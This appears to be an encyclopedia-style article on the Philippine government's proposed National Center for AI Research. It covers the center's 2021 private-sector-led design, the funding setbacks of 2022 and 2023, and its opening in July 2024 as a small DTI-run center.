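# The proposed National Center for AI Research in the Philippines

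## What the center was meant to do, and why, in 2021

The National Center for AI Research (N-CAIR) was a plan for a shared laboratory where Philippine companies, universities and government offices could get help with artificial intelligence. The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), the ministry responsible for business and small enterprise, proposed it in 2021. Private companies were to run the center, and micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) were to be among its main clients. It never opened in that form, but DTI opened a smaller, state-funded center in July 2024.

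Rafaelita Aldaba, DTI's undersecretary for competitiveness and innovation, announced the plan in March 2021. Trade Secretary Ramon Lopez launched the National AI Strategy Roadmap, which contained the plan, at an online event on 5 May.

### Who wrote the proposal

Work on the roadmap had begun almost two years earlier. DTI announced a task force in July 2019, and on 7 November that year Aldaba signed an agreement with two data scientists, Christopher Monterola and Erika Legara of the Asian Institute of Management, a business school in Metro Manila. Ibañez reported in *DTI engages data scientists for AI industry road map* that DTI already wanted the roadmap to cover AI laboratories, among other ideas. Legara wrote in *AI Roadmap for the Philippines*, on her own website, that the government had chosen the pair to craft the national strategy. Lopez credited them at the launch with the research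 and analysis behind it. So Aldaba commissioned the proposal and became its chief advocate, while the two academics seem to have supplied much of its content. Legara went on to lead the center that opened in 2024, as DTI announced at the time.

The drafters held focus groups with more than 30 executives and founders from the country's three main island groups. Some of the local evidence in DTI's roadmap came from a school close to the drafters, the Asian Institute of Management. It includes 25 student projects, which the school's partners valued at $10 million for 2019 and $40 million for 2020, and a forecasting model that might save one manufacturer up to ₱100 million a year in waste. These estimates came from people with a stake in the projects.

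The roadmap has two pillars: implementation (using AI) and innovation (advancing the technology). Under these, it lists four "dimensions" (infrastructure, research and development, workforce, and regulation), then seven imperatives, then 42 tasks with the agencies responsible for each. Building N-CAIR is only one of these tasks, number 27, under research and development, but several others were connected to it, and Aldaba later called it the roadmap's main recommendation.

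### The mandate

N-CAIR was to employ research scientists and research engineers full time, including well-known foreign experts from whom local staff could learn. They would do basic research to improve algorithms, with benefits more than three years away, and work with companies on applied research that could be put to use within about three years. DTI proposed to measure the basic research by publications and conference talks, and the applied research by jobs, patents, industry investment and the money that firms earned or saved.

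DTI also wanted a National Data Center, a single store for public datasets, other government data and even private data, all in machine-readable form. A National Research Cloud, an idea borrowed from Stanford University, would sell cheap computing time to academics and MSMEs. N-CAIR would build and run both, and keep its own supercomputers for work that suited them better. DTI wanted to pool data partly out of concern about market power. Small firms had complained that large companies held more data and so understood the market better, and DTI agreed that exclusive control of customer data could entrench the largest companies.

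Lopez described the center's commercial role in his launch speech, which DTI published. He offered its consultancy services to government agencies, industries and other research centers, and said these would "sustain" the work, which implies paying clients. Companies could use the center's equipment and knowledge "as a form of a shared office" instead of setting up their own laboratories. He wanted the research to be "market-driven", starting from problems that industry brought in.

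N-CAIR was also meant to train people. Lopez said those who studied or worked there would become "attractive hires for companies". That would help the economy, but the center would keep losing its best people in a country where, according to DTI, data specialists were scarce.

Universities and research institutes were to lend the center enough scientists to get started. DTI also expected close ties with bodies such as the International Rice Research Institute, the Philippine Genome Center and the Philippine Space Agency. N-CAIR would help the government improve public services as the national ID system rolled out. It would also incubate start-ups and give multinationals a place to try joint projects. DTI suggested that the center host a "regulatory sandbox", in which regulators let firms test new products under supervision.

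The center would combine the work of a university laboratory, a consulting firm, a public archive and a computing utility. That is a lot for one institution, because each has different customers and needs different managers. DTI did not rank these functions, but Monterola did narrow the subject matter. He told reporters that in its first three to five years the center would concentrate on agricultural technology and aquaculture, transportation and urban science, smart manufacturing, healthcare, and disaster management (Ibañez, 2021, *Philippines plans to establish artificial intelligence research center*).

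### What "private sector-led" meant

DTI's press release for the launch, *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2021), called the center "private sector-led", and Lopez used the same phrase in his speech. Monterola said that private companies would run it. Lopez explained why in August, in remarks reported in The Philippine Star's *DTI eyes AI research center by year-end* (2021). He said the government had started the project but was "rallying the big companies" to lead so that the center could be more nimble and survive "even if we are no longer here". The administration had less than a year left in office. He hoped to incorporate the center before the end of 2021.

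The phrase does not appear in the roadmap itself, which reads like a plan for a public institution. DTI made five government bodies responsible for building N-CAIR: itself, the science department, the planning agency, the communications department and the commission on higher education. It recommended starting with a government-funded program of hackathons, focus groups and short research projects, which would grow into the center once it had results to show. Two of the four foreign models it listed, Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, are state bodies. In the chapter on funding, DTI argues for an extra $0.8 billion a year in research spending nationwide but gives no cost for the center.

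Lopez's answer was that big companies would own N-CAIR and pay for the parts that earned nothing. This seems to conflict with DTI's reason for the data center, which was to pool data because large firms already had too much of an advantage over small ones. Large firms would now lead the institution that held the pooled data. Rules on access and governance might have resolved this conflict, but DTI had not published any when it launched the plan.

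### What a small firm would get

One use that Lopez named was predicting when factory equipment needs maintenance. A workshop owner, for example, might run a press until it breaks and lose days of output, or replace parts on a fixed schedule and throw away some that would have lasted longer. With AI, sensors record the press's vibration, temperature and power use. An engineer matches the readings to a log of past breakdowns and trains a model to recognize the pattern that tends to come before a failure. The owner then gets a warning and books the repair for a quiet day. DTI's roadmap includes an estimate from the consultancy Kearney and the Singapore investment firm EDBI that this cuts maintenance costs by more than 30%.

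Suppose the workshop spends ₱1 million a year on maintenance. A 30% saving is ₱300,000, which has to cover the sensors, the computing and the specialist. A full-time specialist would probably use up all of it. But if ten workshops share one who costs ₱900,000 a year, each pays ₱90,000 and has ₱210,000 left for sensors and computing. Workshops can also pool their data. One with two presses that each fail once a year records ten breakdowns in five years, which is very little to train a model on, while fifty such workshops record a hundred in one year.

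The scheme depends on several things outside the center's control. Manufacturers in the focus groups said they could not afford sensors, so DTI planned to set up a separate lending service with the science department. DTI also warned that AI has no value in an organization that does not yet do ordinary data analysis, so a workshop with no breakdown log would have to start by keeping one. The fifty workshops, some of them competitors, would also have to agree to hand over their records.

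### The case for a shared laboratory

The example supports the sponsors' most direct argument, that a firm should not have to pay for its own laboratory, but it is a stronger argument for sharing experts than for sharing machines. In an October 2020 speech to a coalition of companies, DTI (2020) had itself said that AI needs no "big and sophisticated machines" and draws mainly on human expertise. Some projects would have used the roadmap's supercomputers, but most small firms would have come for advice.

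They might also have got that advice elsewhere. When EDBI (2020) announced the Kearney study, it reported that people in the region overestimated the shortage of AI talent, because capable models and providers were now easy to get. If that is right, the workshop owner can hire a provider.

A commercial provider has much less reason to convince an owner who has never considered AI. DTI listed among the main barriers that many firms did not know what AI could do for them and could not relate to foreign examples. A center that published worked local cases, with costs and savings, could have helped thousands of firms at once. But it could not have billed most of them, and N-CAIR was supposed to support itself through consultancy. The strongest reason to build it was therefore a reason to fund it publicly, and the sponsors were trying to do without public money.

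### The $92 billion

DTI most often cited a 12% gain in GDP, worth $92 billion, by 2030, a figure from the same Kearney and EDBI study. Lopez quoted it at the launch, and Aldaba was still quoting it in June 2022. It is an estimate of what adopting AI across the whole economy could add, and Lopez presented it that way in the Philippine News Agency's *DTI eyes PH as AI powerhouse in region*. DTI did not estimate how much of the gain would depend on N-CAIR.

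EDBI said the forecast regional gain depended on "razor-sharp execution" and listed obstacles including a fragmented AI industry, restrictive data governance and resistance inside organizations. A shared center might have eased the fragmentation, but it would have had no authority over data law or over managers who resisted change.

Part of the $92 billion gain is ordinary economic growth, because Aldaba's slides, *The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy for the Philippines*, give the gain as a share of 2030 GDP. If $92 billion is 12% of 2030 GDP, the economy would be worth about $770 billion that year, roughly double the $370 billion that DTI used for the Philippines in the roadmap. At the economy's 2021 size, a 12% gain would have been about $44 billion.

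Later estimates were lower. The United Nations Development Programme's *Turning AI into a Force for Competitiveness in the Philippines* put the additional value from AI adoption in key industries at $50.7 billion by 2030. The London research agency Public First estimated ₱1.8 trillion, or $31 billion, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines Could Unlock ₱1.8 Trillion in Growth Through AI* (2025). Public First produced its Southeast Asian estimates for a regional project that Google commissioned. These studies do not all measure the same thing, so the lower figures do not refute Kearney's, but a range from $31 billion to $92 billion is too wide to budget around. Adoption has also been slow. In March 2026 the science department said that only about 15% of Philippine companies were using advanced AI tools, most of them large and urban (PhilSTAR Tech, 2026).

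The center could still be a good investment. If it delivered one-thousandth of the $92 billion, that would be $92 million, several times the $20 million that DTI had in mind for it by 2022. But DTI had no evidence that N-CAIR would deliver even that much, though the small government-funded projects in the roadmap could have provided some.

### After outsourcing

Lopez and Aldaba presented AI as the successor to business process outsourcing, the call centers and back offices that serve foreign companies from the Philippines. The industry earned $26.7 billion in 2020 and directly employed 1.32 million people. Lopez hoped that AI would become a comparable source of foreign exchange. Aldaba said at the launch that success in AI would be the country's biggest development since outsourcing (DTI, 2021).

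Some of the roadmap's figures make this argument more urgent and less comfortable. The Kearney examples include AI systems that cut customer service requests by 21 to 30% and self-service tools that cut customer service costs by a similar amount. Companies that buy call-center work save money this way, but the Philippines, which sells it, loses business unless its workers move on to more difficult work.

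N-CAIR might have helped them do so by training some specialists and developing services for outsourcing firms to sell. But outsourcing is not among the five priority fields that Monterola gave, and DTI assigned most of the retraining in the roadmap to other agencies. Lopez also spoke of a "rich local talent pool", whereas the roadmap describes a shortage of research personnel and national research spending below 0.2% of GDP, compared with a regional average of 0.76%. Both can be true, since a country may have many capable graduates but few of the experienced researchers that a research center needs first.

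### Multinationals and start-ups

At the launch, Aldaba said the center was "important in attracting tech companies like Google, Facebook, and Amazon" to do AI research in the Philippines. DTI set a target of at least five recognized foreign brands by 2023.

A center with good staff and data would give such companies someone to work with, but it would not change the other things they consider when choosing a location. Fixed broadband in the Philippines averaged 27 megabits per second in October 2020, against 88 worldwide, and AI investment was less than one US cent per person in 2019, against 37 cents in Thailand. The roadmap's order of events is also more cautious than Aldaba's, with multinationals arriving after successful research projects. On that order, a target of 2023 looks very early for a center that did not yet exist.

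By June 2022 Aldaba was also justifying the center by the growing number of Philippine start-ups using AI as a core technology, which had passed 50 in fields from finance to healthcare, according to BusinessMirror (2022). The country therefore had people able to build AI products, though the count doesn't show what their companies lacked. Cheap computing and access to public data would probably have helped most of them. But some relied on selling AI services to other businesses, and the center's consultancy could have undercut them if it had free premises or public support.

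### First reactions

The outsourcing industry welcomed the plan. Rey Untal, president of the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, called N-CAIR the most tangible initiative in the roadmap and urged the government to "go full blast" in setting it up, according to Manila Bulletin's *PH to establish AI research center* (2021). He saw few opportunities for professionals in his industry to learn advanced skills, and he offered to give the center real problems from the industry's clients to work on. His offer linked N-CAIR to outsourcing in a more practical way than anything in Monterola's list of priorities.

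Tirso Ronquillo, president of Batangas State University, wanted the government to move faster. His university ran a technology park that had kept hosting start-ups through the pandemic, and he said it needed more start-ups and infrastructure support from the state. The two men's approval shows that the center had willing partners, but it is weak evidence that the plan was sound, because both spoke as members of DTI's launch panel and led institutions that stood to gain from the center.

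Senator Win Gatchalian, who chaired the Senate committee on basic education, also praised the proposal. In a press release from the Senate of the Philippines, *Gatchalian lauds proposed AI research center* (2021), he argued that senior high schools had to teach the skills that later AI training would build on, and that this required highly qualified teachers and internet connections in public schools. The center would depend on graduates of these schools but could do little to improve the schools themselves.

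Manila Bulletin's editorial *Leveling up to AI* (2021), published on 23 May, was the most sceptical of these early responses. It called DTI's enthusiasm "laudable" but warned of competition from India, a rival in outsourcing that was already the world's fourth-largest producer of AI research papers. Indian investors had put an estimated $1.2 billion into AI deals between 2015 and 2019, US investors had put $858 million into Indian AI companies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were well established there. The editorial called N-CAIR the linchpin of the country's bid, but said the government still had to persuade investors, in the middle of a pandemic, that Filipino talent was worth their money.

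## The search for private and public money, 2022 to 2023

In June 2022, in his last weeks as trade secretary, Lopez said that the country's biggest conglomerates had agreed to invest $20 million, about ₱1 billion, in the center. He did not name the companies. "They're funding it, putting equity," he said in an interview carried by Visayan Daily Star's *Conglomerates investing $20-M for AI center*. Equity would give the companies shares in the center, and Lopez said they were already preparing its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission. By this time DTI was usually calling the project the Center for AI Research (CAIR).

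### Two accounts of the pledge

Lopez said he could not dictate the pace because there was "no government fund" in the project. BusinessMirror printed this alongside a rather different account from Aldaba, who had just spoken at an online business forum. She described a public-private partnership that DTI had discussed at length with many of the conglomerates, though the talks had stopped during the elections and had yet to resume. She said some companies had offered buildings and multinational technology firms were also interested, "but right now we need to raise funds". The money would pay for powerful computers and scientists' salaries. She hoped the center could begin operating that year, or in 2023 at the latest.

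Lopez also said that the groundwork was finished and only the funding was still to come, so neither official claimed that the companies had paid anything. They disagreed about how firm the companies' promise was. Lopez spoke of an agreement among companies that were "together in this", while Aldaba said that the talks had to start again.

Her version was probably more accurate. She was running the project, while Lopez was about to leave office and had told The Philippine Star the year before that he wanted AI to be among his legacies. He named no companies, so nobody could ask them whether they had agreed.

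Aldaba contrasted her plan with Vietnam, which already had a government-funded AI research center tied to a university. In the Philippines the private sector would lead, with support from the government and universities. Lopez had defended private leadership in 2021 as more nimble, but the Philippine center was looking for money while Vietnam's was already open. One case doesn't settle which model is better, but a government that pays for a center can at least decide when to start it, which Lopez had just said he could not do.

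### The opening that was announced for September

Alfredo Pascual succeeded Lopez when President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. took office at the end of June. On 22 August he told a briefing held by foreign chambers of commerce that CAIR would be inaugurated on 9 September, according to an ABS-CBN story that ECCP reprinted as *PH AI research center to open in September* (2022). He listed precision farming, smart manufacturing, healthcare and smart cities as its fields, and added AI-powered outsourcing.

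UnionBank, a commercial bank chaired by Erramon Aboitiz, held a ceremony on 9 September to open its five-story Innovation Campus in San Pedro, a city in Laguna province south of Manila. On the sidelines, Pascual signed a memorandum of understanding with the bank and with Global Learning Solutions, a training company. UnionBank would house CAIR on the campus for free and provide the "necessary support" to establish and run it, according to Manila Bulletin's *DTI, UnionBank, GLS to promote innovation, digital transformation* (2022). The training company would teach small firms for free, and DTI would coordinate.

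The same terms covered an "Industry 4.0 pilot factory", where small manufacturers could try out robots and other connected machinery. Three weeks earlier, Aldaba had put the factory's initial cost at ₱300 million to ₱400 million and hoped to open it in 2023 (Crismundo, 2022, *DTI to open P400-M cutting-edge tech factory in 2023*). The German engineering company Siemens was another early partner in the factory.

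Ochave, writing in BusinessWorld, described the memorandum as "outlining the three partners' intent to establish and operate" the two facilities. DTI's published account gives no funding amount, opening date or staff numbers. Pascual called the signing "just the beginning" in a statement published in Daily Tribune's *DTI, UnionBank, GLS promote innovation, digitization*.

Marcos opened the campus and praised the bank at some length. His address, *Speech by President Ferdinand Romualdez Marcos Jr. During the Inauguration* (2022), mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of skills the country needed, and does not mention CAIR. *City of San Pedro, Laguna* (2022), by the presidential broadcaster RTVM, names two occupants of the building: UnionDigital, the bank's digital arm, and an institute for digital transformation that the bank had founded with Global Learning Solutions.

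There seems to be no public record that CAIR was separately inaugurated in 2022, that the conglomerates registered a company for it, or that they paid any of the $20 million. By the end of that day, the project had gained only a promise of free space from one bank.

### How a request reaches the national budget

DTI was also seeking public money. Each year, departments send their budget requests to the Department of Budget and Management (DBM), which reviews them and assembles the National Expenditure Program, the budget that the president proposes to Congress. The House and Senate hold hearings, amend the proposal and reconcile their versions, and the president signs the result into law. The president can strike out items but cannot add any, according to Inquirer's *The PH budget process* (2025). So if DBM leaves out a project, only Congress can add it.

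DBM funds new programs last. It first sets aside what existing programs need to continue, then uses what is left to expand them and, "if funds are available", to start new ones. For the 2024 budget, it also warned departments that it would include only "implementation-ready" proposals, with procurement milestones and specific locations. Research proposals in technology and engineering also needed the science department's endorsement, a rule that would probably have applied to CAIR. These rules appear in the call for proposals that DPWH, the public works department, passed on to its staff in *Department Memorandum Circular No. 05, Series of 2023* (2023).

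The 2023 rules were similar for buildings, since DBM would consider only "shovel-ready" infrastructure. They were more favorable to DTI in that DBM's *National Budget Memorandum No. 143* (2022) lists carrying out the department's industrial innovation strategy, which included its AI plans, among the priorities for new spending.

New proposals for 2023 were due on 31 May 2022. If DTI met that deadline, it had already asked for public money when Lopez said in June that the project had none. His statement would still have been accurate, but DTI would have been less confident in the conglomerates than he sounded. Or DTI may have added the request after the change of government.

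### The hearing of 3 October 2023

DTI defended its proposed 2024 budget of ₱7.909 billion before a Senate finance subcommittee on 3 October 2023. Senator Loren Legarda, the Senate president pro tempore, asked about CAIR, one of the department's unfunded programs. Aldaba replied that DTI had been proposing ₱200 million for the center for two years without success, according to GMA News' *PH as AI 'center of excellence' among DTI's goals*. DBM had left it out of the proposed budgets for 2023 and 2024. Legarda said there must be a reason, but Inquirer's *DTI's AI research hub still unfunded in 2024 nat'l budget, says exec* (2023) noted that Aldaba did not give one.

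The ₱200 million was meant to pay for a building for data scientists and research engineers, their salaries, and supercomputers, according to Malaya's *DTI seeks add'l budget for AI center*. It was worth about $3.6 million at the exchange rate DBM used for the 2024 budget, less than a fifth of what Lopez had said the conglomerates would invest and well below Aldaba's estimate for the pilot factory. The request was modest for a department with a budget of almost ₱8 billion, and it seems unlikely that the money could have covered all three items for long.

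DTI had also not decided where to put the center. Pascual told the senators that the department had suggested a new building but that "developments" might allow it to use other locations, including space from a private company. DBM had asked for specific locations, so the indecision alone might have counted against the proposal, though nobody at the hearing gave it as the reason.

#### The space in San Pedro

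The private space was the floor area that UnionBank had promised a year earlier. Jose reported in the Filipino-language newspaper Remate that Pascual and Aldaba had confirmed that Aboitiz and UnionBank had provided a place in San Pedro, but DTI lacked the resources to use it yet. Aldaba put it slightly less strongly, saying DTI could not "fully utilize" the space because it had no money to hire people or buy supercomputers.

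In June 2022 she had said that the private fundraising would pay for computers and scientists. Sixteen months later she asked the Senate to fund both. Her request is the strongest sign that the $20 million had not arrived, or at least not in any significant amount. By then, BusinessWorld was describing the $20 million as the cost of building the center, with the private sector contributing to it (Ordoñez, in *ADB eyes $300-M loan to boost Philippine tech adoption*).

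#### Whom the center was for

Pascual said DTI had modeled the center on Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), one of the state bodies the roadmap had listed. "It supports industry, not academic research," he told the subcommittee. That role was narrower than the 2021 mandate.

Pascual wanted the center to concentrate on small firms. He said large companies could "take care of themselves" because they were already bringing in consultants, some from abroad. Aldaba described a wider clientele that included start-ups, large companies and multinationals. If Pascual was right, the conglomerates had little need for the center's services, which may help explain why they were slow to pay for it. They might still have donated out of goodwill or to please the government, but Lopez had said they were buying equity, and it is not clear what return they could expect from a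 center meant for customers with very little to spend.

#### Legarda's objection

Legarda argued that DTI was doing things in the wrong order. A building would take at least two years, and the department would buy computers only after that, so research would start in "2025 and beyond". By that time, she said, the country's Southeast Asian neighbors would be advanced in AI and the Philippines would have nothing. She asked why workshops, training and research could not go ahead in the meantime. Senator Mark Villar, the subcommittee's chair and a former public works secretary, supported her.

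Aldaba answered that DTI was already running many workshops and seminars to make people aware of what AI could do, but that research needed staff and supercomputers the department could not afford. She accepted that some research and development could begin without a building of its own, according to Malaya.

Her answer is convincing on salaries but weaker on the supercomputers. Seminars can persuade a factory owner to consider AI, but somebody still has to build the model, and DTI had no money to hire anyone to do it. On the supercomputers, DTI had played down the need for big machines in 2020, and a small team can rent computing time while it finds out how much it needs. Legarda's point also weakened the case for the request as DTI had framed it. DTI already had the offer of a building, so a smaller sum for a few scientists and some rented computing might have started the work sooner.

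#### Jobs, ethics and a governance framework

Villar said other countries were worried about how AI might affect workers, and that the Philippines should learn how to use it to help its industries. Ordoñez noted that the Asian Development Bank (ADB), a regional lender based in Metro Manila, had reported in July that automation put 20% of Philippine workers at high risk of losing their jobs. Pascual said the center would keep studying the effect on employment, including which jobs would be affected, and would also take up AI ethics.

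Aldaba treated the rules for AI as separate from the center, which she presented as only one of the roadmap's recommendations. DTI was forming a task force to help the government write a governance framework. She said DTI needed the framework because "AI can also be used to promote bad things" and the department was promoting "good AI and responsible AI". In the remarks reporters quoted, she did not define either term or say what powers the framework would give anyone.

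DTI could at least start on such a framework without supercomputers. The center would have to fund the research that Pascual described from its own budget, and this was another activity that paying clients were unlikely to support. A company might hire the center to automate its billing, but it would have little reason to pay for a public study of how many billing clerks will lose their jobs.

The subcommittee approved the department's budget the same day and sent it to the full Senate. The total was still ₱7.909 billion (Bacelonia, 2023, *DTI's 2024 proposed budget set to proceed to Senate plenary*), so the senators had not added the ₱200 million at that stage.

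### A loan for something larger

Pascual also told the same hearing that the ADB had offered a loan of around $300 million to $400 million, so DTI was thinking of placing the AI center inside a larger "innovation hub". He said the bank was encouraging the Philippines to create the center, but the country would have to provide counterpart funding. DTI would presumably have had to seek that through the national budget, where it had already failed twice to get ₱200 million.

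He gave more detail on 14 October at a conference at Batangas State University. According to Manila Bulletin's *DTI to establish a national innovation hub* (2023), the hub would be a DTI Innovation Gateway in Manila and would house the AI center, the pilot factory, an academy for small firms and a one-stop shop for government services to business. It was no longer certain that either of the two facilities promised to San Pedro would go there.

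Talavera (2023), in *DTI seeking $400 million loan for national innovation gateway*, reported that besides the gateway, the loan program would pay for plans to modernize priority industries, support for start-ups, regional innovation hubs, and training for DTI and other institutions. Aldaba told reporters on 3 November that the loan would be $200 million to $400 million. Even the lower figure was worth about ₱11 billion, more than DTI's proposed budget for 2024.

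A loan of that size could have paid for a much better center than ₱200 million would. The loan also tied the center to a building project that had barely begun. Aldaba said DTI was still negotiating and had yet to do a feasibility study (Tabile, 2023, *DTI seeking 400M in funding from ADB for national innovation gateway*). She hoped construction would start in 2025 and thought it would take months, as she said a similar project in Indonesia had. Asked whether DTI could close the deal in the first half of 2024, she said, "I don't think so." Legarda had complained a month earlier about a plan that would delay research until 2025, and this one would take at least as long.

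The National Development Company, a state-owned investment firm linked to DTI, was meanwhile planning a second AI center. Its general manager told CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, that the company planned to launch the Philippine AI Research Center in the first quarter of 2024. The project also covered financial technology and blockchain, and it too was waiting for funds and DTI's approval.

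The ADB loan was still under discussion in July 2024, when The Manila Times (2024) put it at $400 million. That month DTI opened a much smaller center with money it had received under the Tatak Pinoy Act, a new industrial policy law.

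## Opening as a small government center in 2024

President Marcos signed the Tatak Pinoy ("Proudly Filipino") Act on 26 February 2024. It commits the government to helping Philippine companies make more varied and more sophisticated products. SunStar's *DTI lauds signing of Tatak Pinoy Act* (2024) reports that DTI welcomed the law as a boost to its efforts to set up CAIR. The act does not name an AI center. Its closest provision directs a new Tatak Pinoy Council to identify infrastructure needs, such as innovation hubs with "advanced and emerging technology centers".

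### How the law paid for the center

*Republic Act No. 11981* (2024) did not set an amount of funding for its implementation. Departments were to pay the first costs from their existing budgets, and Congress would fund later years through the annual budget.

DBM had twice left CAIR out of the president's proposed budget, where the center would have been a new item, but DTI could now pay for it as part of carrying out a law, with money that Congress had already approved. The center's sponsors were also well placed to get some of that money, since the trade secretary chairs the council and Aldaba's group within DTI served as its interim secretariat. But the act solved the funding problem only for the first year. After that, CAIR would again depend on the annual budget, which starts with DBM.

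When officials signed the law's implementing rules on 22 May, Pascual said DTI had budgeted around ₱350 million for it in 2024. He said this would make it easy to start, whereas some earlier laws had gone a year without money, Tabile reported in BusinessWorld. But Senator Juan Edgardo "Sonny" Angara, who co-wrote the bill, said part of the money would pay for the secretariat and the rest would be "spread out; it's not a lot". Angara was education secretary by the time his department took over the center in 2025.

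The source of the ₱350 million within DTI's budget is unclear. The 2024 budget law, as published by the Department of Budget and Management, gives DTI's main office ₱6.2 billion but has no separate line for Tatak Pinoy or CAIR. The most likely source is the ₱637 million that the central office had for plans and programs to develop competitive industries. Congress passed the Tatak Pinoy bill on 13 December 2023, less than two weeks before the budget law's publication date, so legislators may have enlarged an existing line with the new law in mind. The budget also includes ₱200 million for Malikhaing Pinoy, DTI's program for creative industries. DTI had requested the same amount for CAIR, so the size of that request was probably not the main obstacle.

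### Aldaba's plan in May

At the signing of the rules, Aldaba told reporters that CAIR would get about ₱75 million of the ₱350 million. DTI was already buying equipment and interviewing data scientists, and wanted to start with six or seven of them. She expected to open the center in June or early July, Manila Bulletin reported.

DTI was leasing a 1,000-square-meter floor in Makati, Metro Manila's main business district. CAIR would share it with some of Aldaba's staff, co-working space for start-ups and the Industry 4.0 pilot factory. DTI's budget for the whole law was now about what Aldaba had once estimated for the factory alone, so the factory had presumably shrunk too. The plan no longer included UnionBank's free space in San Pedro. Clients and recruits could reach Makati more easily, which might explain why DTI was willing to pay rent.

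DTI had not yet recruited any technology companies as partners and was still writing the criteria for choosing them. Aldaba said the department was trying to engage Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Siemens, Bosch, Oracle and Nvidia. She wanted such companies to do research at the center and to provide training.

Unlike Pascual at the Senate hearing, she still wanted CAIR to serve large companies as well as MSMEs. Her approach made more sense for a center that would have to earn money, because few small firms could pay much for research.

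### The launch of 3 July

DTI launched CAIR and Roadmap 2.0 together at a hotel in Mandaluyong, Metro Manila, with support from the ADB. The day before, DTI (2024) announced that the event would mark the official start of the center's operations.

Roadmap 2.0 updates the 2021 roadmap to cover generative AI and gives more attention to ethics and governance. It has 30 tasks instead of 42. The OECD's summary, *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026), describes CAIR as a national hub for partnerships between universities, industry and government. DTI identified much the same barriers to adoption as in 2021.

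DTI also wanted the country to raise its research spending from 0.30% of GDP to 1%. CAIR's budget was far too small to raise that share noticeably.

#### The team and its partners

DTI (2024) named six people in its account of the launch. Legara, who had co-authored the original strategy, led the center as chief AI and data officer, and Sebastian Ibañez was her deputy. The data scientists were Jose Marie Antonio Minoza, Alvin Alon, Sebastian Felipe Bundoc and Christian Villarin.

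Amazon Web Services is the only one of the eight companies Aldaba had named in May that appears in DTI's account. CAIR was exploring the company's AI tools for public services, starting with healthcare and then agriculture. Amazon Web Services sells computing over the internet, so CAIR could have been anything from a research partner to an ordinary customer. DTI was also talking to AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI program, about research suited to Southeast Asian industries. DTI announced no contract, budget or named project with either organization.

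#### The first projects

Pascual planned four projects for the rest of 2024, two for the government and two for companies, according to the Philippine News Agency (2024). He did not name the clients or subjects in the remarks it published. ABS-CBN's *PH sets up first AI hub for training and research* reported him saying that the center's early research would help businesses cope with AI and its effect on jobs. CAIR would also train workers in AI skills.

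Arsenio Balisacan, who headed the National Economic and Development Authority (NEDA), the government's planning agency, endorsed the center and the roadmap the next day. He said they could help workers adjust to AI, but that displaced workers would also need retraining. He also pressed for a bill to make internet access cheaper (NEDA, 2024). A research center could do little about retraining or internet prices, and Balisacan did not announce any money for CAIR in his statement.

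#### The planned move to the University of the Philippines

CAIR's location in Makati was temporary. Pascual intended to move it to the National Innovation Gateway, the hub DTI hoped to build with the ADB loan. He now said the hub would be on the University of the Philippines campus in Diliman, Quezon City.

In February he had described a more dispersed plan, in which the loan would pay for AI research centers at four universities. He named the University of the Philippines and Mariano Marcos State University in the northern province of Ilocos Norte. A third candidate was in Cagayan de Oro, in the south, and the fourth would be in Cebu or Iloilo, in the central islands, according to Inquirer's *UP, MMSU among four innovation hubs groomed by gov't* (2024). It is unclear whether DTI still wanted all four centers in July. It had not yet secured the loan, so the move was still unfunded.

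### ₱70 million or ₱350.5 million

Pascual said at the launch that CAIR had ₱70 million for its first two years. ABS-CBN, however, reported that DTI had received an additional ₱350.5 million in its 2024 budget "to fund CAIR". NoypiGeeks, a technology site, gave both figures and described the ₱70 million as the two-year government subsidy.

The larger figure is almost certainly the whole Tatak Pinoy allocation. It matches the "around P350 million" that Pascual gave in May for carrying out the law, and Aldaba said then that CAIR would get only about ₱75 million of it. ABS-CBN's own story also quotes Pascual saying the center's initial operating money would come from "part of the allocation".

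The ₱75 million and ₱70 million figures still differ slightly. Aldaba may have been rounding, or DTI may have trimmed the budget before the launch. She was also describing a share of the 2024 allocation, while Pascual was describing two years of spending. Pascual's figure is the better one to use because it is later and covers a stated period.

On that basis, CAIR had ₱35 million a year. The two-year total was about 7% of the ₱1 billion that Lopez had announced in 2022, and about a third of the ₱200 million that DTI had twice requested. DTI's 2024 budget included ₱609 million, about 17 times CAIR's annual budget, for other kinds of shared equipment through Shared Service Facilities, a program that supplies machinery for small firms to use jointly.

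₱35 million divided among six people is about ₱5.8 million each. That would probably cover good salaries and some rented computing, but not the supercomputers Aldaba had told the Senate she needed.

### Replacing the subsidy with contracts

Pascual wanted CAIR to take on research contracts from companies and other clients, and to start earning money in 2024. He said the income would eventually cover the center's expenses "so we can minimize the subsidy that we require from the government".

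Aldaba reportedly expected the center to support itself within three years. The only source for this seems to be NoypiGeeks, which paraphrased her and did not say where or when she spoke. DTI did not mention the target in its releases on the launch, and Pascual gave no date, saying only "eventually" and "at some point". She may well have said it, but it is safer to treat three years as a reported hope than a published commitment. A three-year target would also have left a funding gap, because the ₱70 million covered only two years.

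The target would have been hard to meet. Four projects in half a year is eight a year, and if half were for companies, CAIR would have had four commercial clients. To cover ₱35 million, each would have had to pay almost ₱9 million. If the government clients also paid full price, the average would fall to about ₱4.4 million. A large bank or manufacturer could afford that, but not a workshop hoping to save ₱300,000 a year on maintenance.

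Meanwhile, in a talk to the exporters' federation Philexport, Legara encouraged small firms to use the center's free services, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Newly created tech center cites benefits of AI to local SMEs*. Fees from large companies could have paid for this work, so the offer doesn't necessarily contradict Pascual's plan. But the center's six people would then have had to do enough commercial work to fund both, while competing with the consultants that, according to Pascual, large companies were already hiring.

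Philippine government offices normally have to hand their income to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it. The 2024 budget law expressly allows the Intellectual Property Office to spend its fees on its own operations but has no such provision for CAIR, so the center's contracts might have earned money for the government without making CAIR any less dependent on the budget.

### How it differed from the 2021 design

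| | Proposed in 2021 | Opened in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private companies would run it | DTI ran it |
| Size | Full-time scientists and engineers, including foreign experts; no published number | Six named staff |
| Money | No published cost; ₱1 billion by 2022 | ₱70 million for two years |
| Equipment | Its own supercomputers, a National Data Center and a National Research Cloud | Some computing to share with clients; Amazon's tools under study |
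| Services | Basic and applied research, consultancy, data, cheap computing, training, support for start-ups | Tailored AI projects, advice and training |

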